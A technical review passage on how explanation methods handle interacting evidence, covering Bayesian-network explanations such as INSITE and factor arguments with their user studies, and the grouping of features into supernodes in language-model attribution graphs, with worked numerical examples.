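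Each feature's weight also depends on the order of the features, because Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use Good's chain rule, which conditions each weight on the features before it. They suggest choosing an order that reflects known dependencies, or otherwise a random order or one based on the weights. When there are many features, they suggest showing only those with weights above a threshold, such as 2 in either direction. In the example of the two tests, a threshold of 2 would hide whichever result came first, since its weight is 0.68, and make the other look like the only important one.

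Most classifiers do not compute the probabilities the method needs, so the analyst must estimate them with a second model. If that is too difficult, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues allow a naive Bayes approximation, which treats the features as independent given the class. But features that are independent within each class are generally not independent within a merged set. If an analyst applied the approximation directly to the sets, the weights of the two tests would sum to 1.37 instead of 4.61.

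The researchers demonstrated the method on a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. One explanation compared the classes 9 and 4 with 3 and 7, using square blocks of pixels as features. The strongest evidence came from parts of the image that would be unusual in a 3 or a 7. The researchers also tested how much the weights changed after small changes to the input. On all but one benchmark dataset, the weights were on average at least as close to the desired stability as the scores from SHAP and LIME, another popular explanation method. The researchers did not test how much the explanations changed when the classes were divided differently.

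To find out whether people could use the explanations, the researchers interviewed ten machine learning practitioners as they worked with the tool. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants examined a model that sorted news articles into six categories using 59 features. They could view explanations for single features or groups of features, and see the classes ruled out all at once or in steps.

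Seven of the ten participants correctly answered questions about why the model had ruled out certain categories. One described the steps as a "story of how the prediction was made". The participants had no strong preference between single features and groups, and all switched between the two. Some of the more experienced participants distrusted the automatic division of the classes.

Seven participants also struggled with prior probabilities during the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. They could still answer questions that depended on priors, perhaps because the tool displayed the relevant probabilities. Two gave wrong answers after confusing a negative weight with a negative feature value. The difficulty with priors is especially concerning for merged classes, because the weights depend partly on the priors within a set, which the tool does not show.

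The study is too small for statistical conclusions, and all the participants were practitioners. They could answer the questions about ruled-out categories precisely only with the stepwise explanations, so the good results do not show that these explanations are better for other tasks. The researchers left comparing different ways of dividing the classes for a later study, so it is unknown whether users would notice that another division could change a feature's weight, or even its sign.

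## How do explanations of Bayesian networks handle evidence that interacts?

A Bayesian network updates the probability of each possible conclusion when a user enters findings. Suermondt and Cooper (1993), in *An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference*, list reasons why the change may surprise a doctor. There may be too many findings to weigh at once, or the findings may conflict. The doctor may not see how a finding bears on the diagnosis, or may disagree with the people who built the network. An explanation therefore has to identify which findings changed the probability and by what route.

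Both tasks become difficult when findings interact. Suppose a target Y depends on two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Y is 1 with probability 0.9 if the bits differ and 0.1 if they match. Seeing one bit leaves the probability at 0.5, because the other bit is as likely to match it as to differ. Seeing a 1 and a 0 raises the probability to 0.9. Each bit alone therefore has a weight of evidence of 0, but together they have a weight of ln 9, or about 2.20.

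| Scoring rule | First bit | Second bit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each bit alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove each bit from the full evidence | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| Add the first bit, then the second | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Shapley value | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

Adding the bits one at a time misses the evidence completely, while removing them one at a time counts it twice. Redundant findings have the opposite problem. In the earlier credit file, which records the same late payment twice, each entry has full weight alone, but removing either one changes nothing.

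### Balance sheets and removal scores

In 1984, Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones proposed explaining a diagnosis with a balance sheet that lists findings for the diagnosis on one side and findings against it on the other, each with its weight of evidence. Šutovský (2013), in *Explaining Inference on a Population of Independent Agents Using Bayesian Networks*, notes that the two assumed a naive Bayes or tree-shaped network. With two possible diagnoses, the weights in a naive Bayes network are additive.

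*Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks* (Almond, Madigan and Mosurski, 1997) draws evidence as a flow through channels between the nodes. The width of a channel shows how much evidence a node would pass on if we knew its state for certain, and a bar inside the channel shows how much it does pass on. The method needs a single path from each finding to the target, so other networks must first be converted into trees. The weight of each finding also depends on an order that the user chooses, so in the two-bit example, whichever bit comes second gets all the credit.

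INSITE, the program that Suermondt and Cooper evaluated, instead measures how much the target's probabilities change when findings are left out. A set of findings is sufficient if leaving out all the others makes little difference, and explanatory if leaving out the set itself makes a large difference. A finding is crucial if it belongs to every set that is both sufficient and explanatory. For the two bits, only the pair is sufficient, so both bits are crucial.

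The definition works less well for the late payment recorded twice. Either entry is sufficient on its own, but neither is explanatory on its own, because leaving one out still leaves the other. Only the pair meets both conditions, so both entries count as crucial, even though a lender could delete either one without changing the result.

Each additional finding doubles the number of sets, so checking every set takes too long when there are many findings. In that case, INSITE scores each finding separately, then tests its selection by leaving out all the findings it did not select. If it scored the two late-payment entries by removing each one alone, it would select neither, but the test would show that omitting both makes a large difference. The test can detect that separate scores are unreliable, but it does not identify which findings interact.

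### Following chains of reasoning

INSITE also looks for the chains of nodes that carry evidence from the findings to the target. It first uses the network's structure to exclude nodes that cannot matter. It then discards a chain if the probabilities of some node along it hardly change. This rule does not apply to a common effect of two nodes in the chain if the user has observed the effect or one of its consequences, because the observation can link the two causes. Finally, INSITE removes individual arrows and checks whether the target's probabilities change.

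Screening nodes one at a time can miss an interaction. Suppose two hidden switches are each on or off with equal probability, and a green lamp and a red lamp both light up exactly when the switches differ. If the green lamp is lit, the red lamp must be lit too. But each switch is still as likely to be on as off, so the screening rule, as Šutovský states it, discards both chains that connect the lamps.

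Suermondt and Cooper tested INSITE with six anesthesia residents and seven medical students. They used ALARM, a network of 37 variables that interprets monitor readings during surgery. The participants assessed ten cases, consulted ALARM with or without INSITE's explanations, and then assessed the cases again. They added an incorrect diagnosis in 7 of the 65 assessments without explanations, but in only 1 of the 65 with them. Their confidence rose in 19 assessments without explanations and 31 with them. The researchers chose only cases that ALARM diagnosed correctly, so the study does not show whether explanations would also increase confidence in a wrong diagnosis.

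Druzdzel and Henrion proposed two other early methods, which avoided numerical scores. One traced only whether each finding made the next node more or less likely. The two bits have no fixed direction of effect, because a 1 on the first bit raises the probability of Y if the second bit is 0 and lowers it if the second bit is 1. The other method listed the most probable complete scenarios consistent with the evidence. A scenario includes both bits, so it can describe their interaction, but it does not measure how much each finding contributed.

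### Building a factor argument

Argument-based methods present the network's reasoning as premises that lead to a conclusion. Timmer and colleagues extract a support graph, a part of the network that connects all the findings to the target through inference steps. In *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, Sevilla (2021) objects that the graph does not separate the effects of premises in the same step.

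Sevilla's alternative draws on Keppens's distinction between convergent and linked arguments. Convergent arguments each support the conclusion independently, like separate rolls of Good's die. The strength of a linked argument depends on whether another argument is present, as with the two bits.

In an example from ASIA, a small textbook network about lung disease, a doctor wants to know the probability of lung cancer in a patient who has an abnormal chest X-ray but no tuberculosis. Tuberculosis and cancer arise independently in the network, so the absence of tuberculosis alone does not change the probability of cancer. But the X-ray suggests that the patient has one of the two diseases, and ruling out tuberculosis then makes cancer more likely.

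To build an argument, Sevilla's method redraws the network as a factor graph. This graph has a node for each variable and each probability table, and it links each table to every variable in it. A simple argument is a path from one finding to the target, alternating between variables and tables. A complex argument combines several paths. In the ASIA example, one path starts at the X-ray and another at tuberculosis, and they meet at the table that connects the two diseases.

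Each table on the way represents an inference step. Let φ be the table, Y the variable whose probability the step updates, and Δ₁ to Δₖ the evidence about the premises. The effect of the step on Y is

Δ_Y = Σ φ × Δ₁ × … × Δₖ / Σ φ

where both sums run over all the variables in the table except Y. An observed premise has Δ equal to 1 for the value we observed and 0 for every other value.

Suppose we know only that the first bit is 1. The numerator is the sum of the two table entries with that value, which is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 for Y = 1 and the same for Y = 0. The denominator is the sum of all four entries, which is 2 for each value of Y. The effect is therefore 1:1, which leaves the odds unchanged. If we also know that the second bit is 0, the numerator is 0.9 for Y = 1 and 0.1 for Y = 0, so the effect is 9:1.

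In a longer argument, the result of one step becomes a premise of the next. If several steps lead to the same variable, the method multiplies their effects. The strength of the whole argument for an outcome is

strength = log [ effect on that outcome / average effect on the other outcomes ]

In the ASIA example, the argument's effect is 0.9515 for cancer and 0.0485 for no cancer, so its strength is log(0.9515/0.0485), or 2.98.

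The step formula is an approximation, and Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) call it "purely heuristic" in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*. One weakness is that it gives equal weight to every value of an unobserved premise. Suppose C is true exactly when A and B are both true, and A has a prior probability of 1/2. When we learn that A is true, the formula multiplies the odds of C by 3, however probable B is. That is correct if B has a probability of 1/2, but if B has a probability of 0.9, the odds should rise by a factor of 11.

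### When two arguments count as one

Two arguments are independent if the product of their separate effects equals the effect of the two together. In the example with A and B, learning that A is true has an effect of 3:1 on C, and so does learning that B is true. The product is 9:1, which would raise the probability of C from 25 to 75 percent. But if A and B are both true, C is certain, so the method presents them as one argument. The two bits also fail the test, since the product of their effects is 1:1 and their joint effect is 9:1.

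Few arguments in a real network are exactly independent, so the method allows a margin of error. For a target with two outcomes, it measures the gap in log-odds between the arguments' joint effect and the product of their separate effects. With more outcomes, it applies the strength formula to the ratio of the joint effect and the product for each outcome, then takes the largest absolute value. If the result is below a threshold, the arguments count as approximately independent. In one of Sevilla's examples, bronchitis affects shortness of breath both directly and through a longer route that involves smoking and lung cancer. The two routes are approximately independent with a threshold of only 0.03.

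The algorithm first lists the simple paths from each finding to the target, leaving out those that pass through another observed variable. For each combination of paths it tries, it divides the paths into smaller arguments in every possible way and compares the product of their effects with the joint effect. If any division gives a product within the threshold of the joint effect, the algorithm rejects the combination; otherwise, it keeps it as a single argument. Finally, it removes arguments that are part of larger ones and sorts the rest by strength. A finding can appear in more than one argument if it reaches the target by several routes, so the arguments need not form a partition of the findings.

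This description follows the 2024 version. The pseudocode printed in 2021 keeps findings combined if any way of dividing them fails the test, which can produce larger arguments than necessary. Suppose a third finding is independent of the two bits. Dividing the evidence into three single findings fails the test because it separates the bits, so the 2021 pseudocode would combine all three. The 2024 version would present the bits as one argument and the third finding as another, because that division passes.

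The number of combinations grows so quickly that Sevilla and colleagues suggest combining no more than two paths. This limit can hide interactions among three or more paths. Suppose Y is probably 1 when an odd number of three fair bits are 1, and probably 0 otherwise. Any one or two of the bits provide no evidence about Y, so every pair passes the independence test. The algorithm would list three arguments with a strength of zero, although the three bits together are strong evidence.

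The method then turns each argument into sentences, using adverbs to show how much the log-odds change. It describes a conclusion as "moderately" more likely if the log-odds rise by 0.5 to 1, and "strongly" more likely if they rise by 1 to 10. An optional contrastive form describes interactions between causes. In the ASIA example, it first states what an abnormality would usually suggest, then how the absence of tuberculosis changes that conclusion.

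### How this differs from Shapley values

As with the X-ray and the swab, equal Shapley values don't show that the two bits interact. Each bit gets 1.10, but two independent findings that each triple the odds of Y would also get 1.10 each, because ln 3 is about 1.10. Factor arguments differ between the two cases. The bits get one joint argument with a strength of 2.20, while the independent findings get two separate arguments with a strength of 1.10 each.

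Factor arguments also show the routes evidence takes through the network. As Sevilla points out, SHAP can show that bronchitis matters for predicting shortness of breath, but not whether the direct route matters more than the one through smoking.

However, Shapley values have the advantage of summing to the exact change in log-odds. They are also well defined for a Bayesian network because it can calculate the probability of the target given any subset of the findings. The network calculates these probabilities before converting them to log-odds, so it avoids the discrepancy that Sudjianto and Burakov describe between averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities.

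### Keeping outcomes separate

This method led Sevilla to the aggregation paradox. An early version merged all the outcomes except the one of interest within each update, and its results were far from those of standard inference algorithms. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* reports that performance improved when Sevilla instead kept a separate number for every outcome until after multiplying all the updates together, but the post gives no figures.

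For the patient with a clear X-ray and a negative swab, the later version represents the effects on flu, pneumonia and a cold as 1 : 0.01 : 1 for the X-ray and 1 : 1 : 0.01 for the swab. Their product is 1 : 0.01 : 0.01, which gives flu the correct probability of 98 percent if the three diseases start out equally likely.

The method still merges outcomes when it computes each argument's strength, because it averages the effects on the other outcomes. The strengths for flu are therefore the same as the weights in the previous section, 0.68 for each result alone and 4.61 for both. The independence test does not detect this gap between the separate and joint strengths, because it compares the complete effects, whose product equals the joint effect exactly. The explanation would list two arguments that each make flu "moderately" more likely. The total is correct, but a reader could not work it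 out from the two strengths.

### Accuracy and user tests

Sevilla compared the arguments with message passing, a standard algorithm that updates probabilities by sending information between neighboring nodes. In 200 random queries on ASIA, multiplying the prior odds by the arguments' effects gave probabilities that were off by 7.8 percentage points on average, while keeping the prior probability was off by 17.2 points. On ALARM, the average errors were 8.6 and 22.4 points. However, the arguments had no advantage on ALARM in median log-odds error, which was 1.63 for the arguments and 1.62 for the prior.

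Sevilla and colleagues later tested the method on seven networks with 5 to 37 variables. The average error was 7 to 14 percentage points, and the method tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. It ranked the probabilities much more accurately. Its rankings had a correlation of at least 0.92 with those from message passing. The method may therefore be useful for identifying the main arguments even when its numbers are unreliable.

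The two lamps are a harder case because each step carries information about only one variable at a time. The green lamp has no effect on the probability of either switch, so the arguments leave the red lamp at 50 percent instead of 100. The approximate form of message passing that inspired the method makes the same mistake, so comparing their results would not reveal the error.

Sevilla and colleagues also asked 25 people to evaluate explanations of inferences in ASIA. Although the network is medical, the participants worked in computer science and engineering, and only two were experienced users of Bayesian networks. The researchers excluded four who misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Each participant saw two scenarios, with three explanations of each. A baseline stated how the target's probability changed, an earlier "incremental" method listed findings for and against the conclusion,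 and the third used factor arguments. All three included pictures of the network.

| Measure | Baseline | Incremental method | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped understand the change (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for most helpful explanation | 9 | 5 | 27 |

Participants judged factor arguments significantly better than both alternatives at helping them understand the change, but not significantly easier to follow than the baseline. The reported significance is probably too strong, because the test treats all 41 votes as independent although they came from 21 people. The study also measured opinions rather than comprehension, since participants did not have to predict what would happen if a finding changed. It did not compare presenting the same findings jointly with presenting them separately. The results support step-by-step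 explanations in general more than they support the independence test.

### Explaining interactions directly

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested comprehension in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*. They measure how much each finding changes the target's probability given all the others, so that the scores don't depend on the order of the findings. In the two-bit example, each bit would score 40 percentage points, although together they add only 40. To make such interactions clear, they explain what a finding contributes alone, how the other findings change the situation, and what it contributes once those are known.

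Their main example is a fictitious skin disease that can cause peeling. A genetic mutation can also cause peeling, so learning about the mutation changes how strongly peeling suggests the disease. The researchers made explanations of this network and another small one by hand, as text, as colors and animations, or as both. They randomly assigned 124 people in the UK to one of these formats or to a standard display without explanations.

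All three formats improved answers about the effect of a finding, the paths involved and the interactions between findings. Some improvement was likely, because the explanations contained many of the answers. The standard display also didn't let users add findings and watch the probabilities change, as real software does, so the study may exaggerate the benefit. Even so, it is evidence that people without much training can understand an explicit description of an interaction.

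Rajput and Kumar (2026), in *Trail-Weighted Influence Scores for Approximate Outcome Prediction in Bayesian Networks*, study when it is safe to ignore weak findings. They score a path by multiplying the strengths of its links and discard findings with low scores. For networks of yes/no variables without common effects, they prove that the resulting error is at most a sum with one term for each discarded finding. This limit holds if each discarded finding is the only relevant one in its branch.

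The limit can fail when findings share a branch. In one example, an intermediate variable has a correlation of 0.1 with the target. Two findings have correlations of 0.9 and 0.99 with the intermediate variable and point in opposite directions. Discarding the more reliable finding changes the target's probability by 0.086, more than the limit of 0.050, because this finding both provides its own evidence and overrides the other one.

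Rajput and Kumar also applied the score to seven standard networks that do contain common effects, where the proof does not hold. On every network, keeping the highest-scoring half of the findings gave smaller errors than keeping a random half. But it was not clearly better than ranking findings by how much information each one provides alone. Both rankings would miss the two bits, because each bit alone is independent of Y and scores zero.

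Ranking findings by the effect of removing them would detect the bits, but it also ignores interactions among the findings that remain. On ALARM, its average error was slightly larger than the path score's (0.0119 versus 0.0102 on the researchers' measure of the difference between probability distributions).

### What the threshold leaves open

Someone has to choose the threshold that determines the groups in Sevilla's method, even though an analyst does not choose the groups directly. Sevilla uses 0.03 in one example and 0.5 in others. The choice can determine whether an explanation mentions the evidence at all. If Y has a probability of 0.6 when the two bits differ, instead of 0.9, the pair has a strength of ln 1.5, or 0.41. The explanation presents one argument of that strength with a threshold of 0.03, but two arguments of zero strength with a threshold of 0.5, even though the probability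 has risen from 50 to 60 percent.

The error in probability that a log-odds threshold allows also depends on the starting probability. A gap of 0.5 corresponds to about 12 percentage points if the probability starts at 50 percent, but only 0.6 points if it starts at 1 percent. The smaller change may still matter for a rare and dangerous disease, so a suitable threshold depends on the user's decision.

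A low threshold produces accurate but complicated arguments, because even weak interactions keep findings together. Some participants in the 2024 study already found the explanations too detailed. *Human-Generated Explanations of Inferences in Bayesian Networks* presents explanations collected from human experts as a model for future algorithms. Designers would have a better basis for choosing a threshold if they compared the groups that different thresholds produce with the findings that experts present together.

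Designers could also show the exact probability next to the one that the listed arguments imply. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, the user would see 60 percent next to 50 percent and know that the list had left something out.

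## Does grouping matter for features inside a language model?

Unlike the nodes of a Bayesian network, which have names such as bronchitis or shortness of breath, a language model's internal parts don't come with names. Researchers must also choose what counts as a part before they can group anything.

A standard test case is the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A model that answers "Austin" might have memorized a link between the two cities, or it might first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Studies have found this inference step in several models. A good explanation should therefore include a step for Texas, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

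### Choosing the units

The obvious unit is the neuron, which produces one number, its activation, for each token. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder instead learns to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input, also using only a few features at a time. "Feature" here means one of these learned units, not an input such as income.

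*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, had between 300,000 and 30 million features. With the largest, an average of 235 features were active on each token.

Replacing neurons with learned features changes the model. In a smaller research model, the largest feature dictionary reproduced the most likely next token for only half of the test prompts. So when Ameisen and colleagues study a single prompt, they add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes.

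### Direct links add up

An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely output. The link from a source s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the weight of the connection. To keep these weights constant, Ameisen and colleagues hold the remaining nonlinear parts of the model, including its attention to earlier tokens, at the values they had on this prompt. The total input to a feature is then the sum of its incoming links.

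For any single target, a supernode's direct effect on the target's input is therefore the sum of its members' links, however the analyst groups the other nodes. The input contains no interaction terms, so a group's Shapley value also equals the sum of its members' Shapley values.

The same is not true of the target's activation, because a feature becomes active only if its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature receives 1 from each of two Texas features and 1 from a "capital" feature. Its activation equals its input if the input is above the threshold, and is 0 otherwise. The table shows how much the two Texas features matter under two possible thresholds.

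| Threshold | Sum of the two links | Sum of the two single removals | Effect of removing both | Group Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

With a threshold of 1.5, removing one Texas feature leaves an input of 2, which is still above the threshold. Removing both leaves 1, so the activation falls from 3 to 0. With a threshold of 2.5, removing either one reduces the activation to 0, so adding the effects of the two removals counts the same loss twice. The attribution graph looks the same in both cases, just as the two banks' features had the same Shapley values.

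A full causal account would have to cover every combination of components. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that this takes 2ⁿ runs of the model for n components, because the parts of a network need not combine linearly. One graph for the Dallas prompt had 42 features after researchers removed the less influential ones, so testing every subset of them would take about 4.4 trillion runs.

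Ameisen and colleagues check a few predictions of each graph by changing features in the actual model. In the sum 36 + 59, they reversed the activation of the features that represent a final digit of 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, which changed the last digit but not the rough size of the answer. They call this kind of validation very coarse. They usually change a whole supernode at once, check only the direction of the effect, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Such a test supports the group as a whole, but it does not show how much each member contributes or whether a different grouping would also pass.

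They also tested pairs of single features, comparing the influence the graph predicts with the effect of removing the earlier feature. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change, but errors grew over later layers.

### What merging does to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduced supernodes because graphs contain many features that play the same role. In one prompt, the model had to complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and spellings. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, and all three had positive links to the same later nodes. The differences between the three might matter in another prompt.

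Links between supernodes are more complicated than links to a single feature because the analyst has to combine the inputs to several target features. Adding these inputs gives larger groups stronger links, while averaging them does not. Positive and negative links can also cancel.

Merging features can change how important they appear, because links with opposite signs partly or fully cancel. To measure a node's overall influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every link, rescale each node's incoming links so that they sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths to the output. Suppose a target receives +3 and −2 from two features and +1 from a third. Scored separately, the first two account for 5/6 of the influence on the target. If the analyst merges them before taking absolute values, their links add up to +1 and their share falls to 1/2. The researchers try to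 avoid this cancellation by merging features whose effects on later nodes have the same sign.

Merging features can misrepresent influence along longer paths even when every link is positive. Suppose one Texas feature gets all its input from the word "Dallas", and a second gets the same amount of input, all from the word "state". The first supplies 90 percent of the input to "say Austin", and the second supplies 10 percent. Tracing the two features separately gives "Dallas" 90 percent of the influence. In a diagram with one merged Texas node, each word supplies half of its input, so each seems responsible for half of the answer. Computing influence on the full graph before merging avoids this mistake, but a reader who sees only the simplified diagram could still make it.

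### Larger dictionaries split features

Which features there are to group also depends on the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature that promoted "during" was active on only some of the prompts. Features also tended to become more specific as the dictionary grew, which researchers call feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, specific features cover cases that a general feature would otherwise cover, so the general feature comes to represent something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

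Splitting a feature can change which features remain in the graph, even if the pieces together do exactly what the original did and the sum of direct links stays the same. A full graph can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. Suppose one feature has 20 percent of the influence and eight others have 10 percent each. The largest feature is kept first. If a larger dictionary splits it into ten pieces with 2 percent each, the other eight features already reach 80 percent, and all ten pieces are removed. The analyst can't fix this by grouping the pieces, because they are removed before grouping starts.

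Some dictionaries also merge features that others keep apart. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The resulting graph was easier to read but hid a pattern in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other across layers. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

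Ameisen and colleagues conclude that concepts exist at several levels of abstraction and that a flat dictionary cannot represent them all. They point to two methods being developed to address this, nested dictionaries (known as Matryoshka autoencoders) and a second autoencoder that finds what related features have in common. Until such methods mature, they group features by hand, which they acknowledge is laborious and probably loses information.

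### Grouping by language model

Annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, automated the work for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. For each feature, they gave GPT-5 mini five texts that strongly activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, and asked for a short description. GPT-5 mini then sorted the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest in batches of 50, and merged or removed groups that seemed redundant or irrelevant. This cost about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

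The instructions tell GPT-5 mini to choose the level of detail based on the prompt. In the Dallas example, neighboring Southern states might form one group while Texas remains separate. A feature that represents Texas must also go in a different group from one that makes the model say "Texas".

Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. A language model wrote a description of each supernode based on the supernode's members. In one test, a language model had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the supernode. In the other, it had to pick which five of ten texts activated the supernode's features.

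| Grouping | Features grouped | Number of groups | Features per group | Correct feature chosen | Correct texts chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, top 100 | 48.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automatic, top 200 | 88.5 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
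| Random groups | | | | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups did about as well as the human ones or better on both tests. But the feature test favors the automatic method, because GPT-5 mini formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions the test uses, while people may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their links. The text test depends less directly on those descriptions, and the human and automatic scores on it are almost equal.

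The scores also can't be used to identify a correct grouping. The automatic method grouped from 27 to 208 features per graph, yet the text scores stayed between 81 and 85 percent. One reason is that the wrong options in both tests come only from features the method left ungrouped, so the tests don't measure whether a feature belongs in one supernode or a neighboring one. If GPT-5 mini merged Texas with Oklahoma and described the result as "Southern states", the scores might not fall, although the graph would no longer show which state led to Austin.

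### Finding the intermediate step

A stronger test uses questions with a known intermediate step. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. Their method produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. Of the other three graphs, two contained suitable features that the method failed to group, and one contained none.

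GPT-5 mini is given the prompt and Gemma's likely answers, so it could propose a Texas group from those alone. The researchers therefore changed the supernodes' activations in Gemma. Doubling the activations raised the probability of the correct answer, and setting them to zero lowered it, whether Gemma had originally been right or wrong. This is good evidence that the groups contain features Gemma uses. Like the earlier tests by Ameisen and colleagues, the experiment tested each group as a whole, so it does not show that every member belongs there.

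The method did much worse on arithmetic. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along parallel paths, one for the final digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues annotated about 200 addition prompts and had a language model classify the names of the 1,885 resulting supernodes. Only 12 described a step of the calculation. Most of the others referred to visible digits and symbols or to saying a number.

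These groups still scored 87 percent on the feature test and 70 percent on the text test in a sample of 20 graphs. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. A group of features that all respond to the digit 4 is easy to describe, but the model may use those features for different parts of the sum.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) give another reason to distrust plausible groups in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*: several interpretability methods, including feature attribution and sparse autoencoders, can reportedly produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing an explanation against explicit alternatives. Researchers could test supernodes by running the same procedure on an untrained model, or by comparing the effect of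 changing a supernode with that of changing other groups of equal size.

Automatic grouping can still help researchers find graphs worth examining. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, had a language model select ten for review, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma had to complete the name of the Academy Award category a film had won, and separate supernodes promoted animation, documentaries and other categories at the same time. A coarser grouping, such as a single "say an award category" supernode, would have hidden this competition between possible answers.

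### Other ways to form supernodes

Patel and colleagues group features by what activates them and what they promote, ignoring the links between features. They describe two alternatives. ADAG, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, clusters neurons by their attribution profiles. Birardi and Paulo use a language model to write new prompts related to the original one, then group features by how they respond to those prompts. A forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, explains that their method uses fixed thresholds on these responses to determine each feature's role, then combines features with matching labels into a supernode.

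These criteria can produce different groups. Grouping by description might join the features for Texas and Oklahoma, which respond to similar texts, even though one promotes Austin and the other Oklahoma City. Grouping by effect on the answer might instead join the features for Texas and for capitals, because both promote Austin despite responding to different texts. As with grouping loan features by meaning or by dependence, the better choice depends on what the explanation is for.

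### Neurons or learned features?

Some researchers argue that dictionaries are unnecessary. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that a network's own neurons are its natural units. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this mainly to the model's architecture and to weak tools, and reports that 99 to 100 percent become easy to interpret with ordinary architectural improvements. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes a related finding from Goodfire, where Cammarata works, that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent.

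Patel and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons on their 100 capital-city prompts. Their method put 60.2 percent of transcoder features into supernodes, but 21.6 percent of neurons. They take the lower share for neurons as a sign that many neurons do not represent a clear concept. For a question about Burlington, the method grouped some transcoder features into a Vermont supernode but found no such supernode among the neurons.

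Part of this difference comes from the number of units. The neuron graphs had about 148 nodes and the transcoder graphs about 45, and the method tends to leave less influential nodes ungrouped. On the 15 human-annotated graphs, it grouped 54 percent of the top 50 transcoder features but only 45 percent of the top 150. Even 45 percent is about twice the share for neurons, although the prompts were different. The comparison also depends on how well GPT-5 mini can describe each kind of unit. Even if Cammarata is right, grouping is still needed because a graph with 32 relevant neurons is hard to read without it.

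### Scores at different levels of detail

Analysts can also attribute an output to larger parts of a model, such as attention heads, which move information between tokens, or whole layers of neurons. Arora, Acharya and colleagues developed a method that works at several of these levels. It learns a score for each component. At each training step, it picks a random number k, leaves the k highest-scoring components mostly intact, and moves the activations of the others toward their values on a contrasting prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the model's original answer.

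The researchers tested the method on large components, the connections between them, individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features. On a public benchmark of 12 combinations of models and tasks, the version that scores connections achieved 5.6, and the next best entry achieved 1.95. The benchmark gives most weight to large sets of components, so the researchers added a measure that rewards small sets. They report that the method does well on both measures across these levels.

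These scores rank components within one level, but summing them does not give valid scores for another level, because adding the same number to every score leaves the method's results unchanged. Suppose three neurons in a layer each score 1, for a total of 3, and an attention head scores 2.5. If we subtract 1 from every score, the ranking of the four components stays the same, but the neurons' total falls to 0, below the head's 1.5. An analyst who wants a score for the whole layer must train the method with the layer as one unit.

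The method's sets are nested, so its top ten components always include its top five. This gives a consistent ranking, but if the components interact, there may be no ranking that is best at every size. Suppose component A preserves 60 percent of an effect alone, B and C preserve all of it together but nothing separately, and adding either one to A does not help. Then A is the best single component, but the best pair is B and C, which excludes A.

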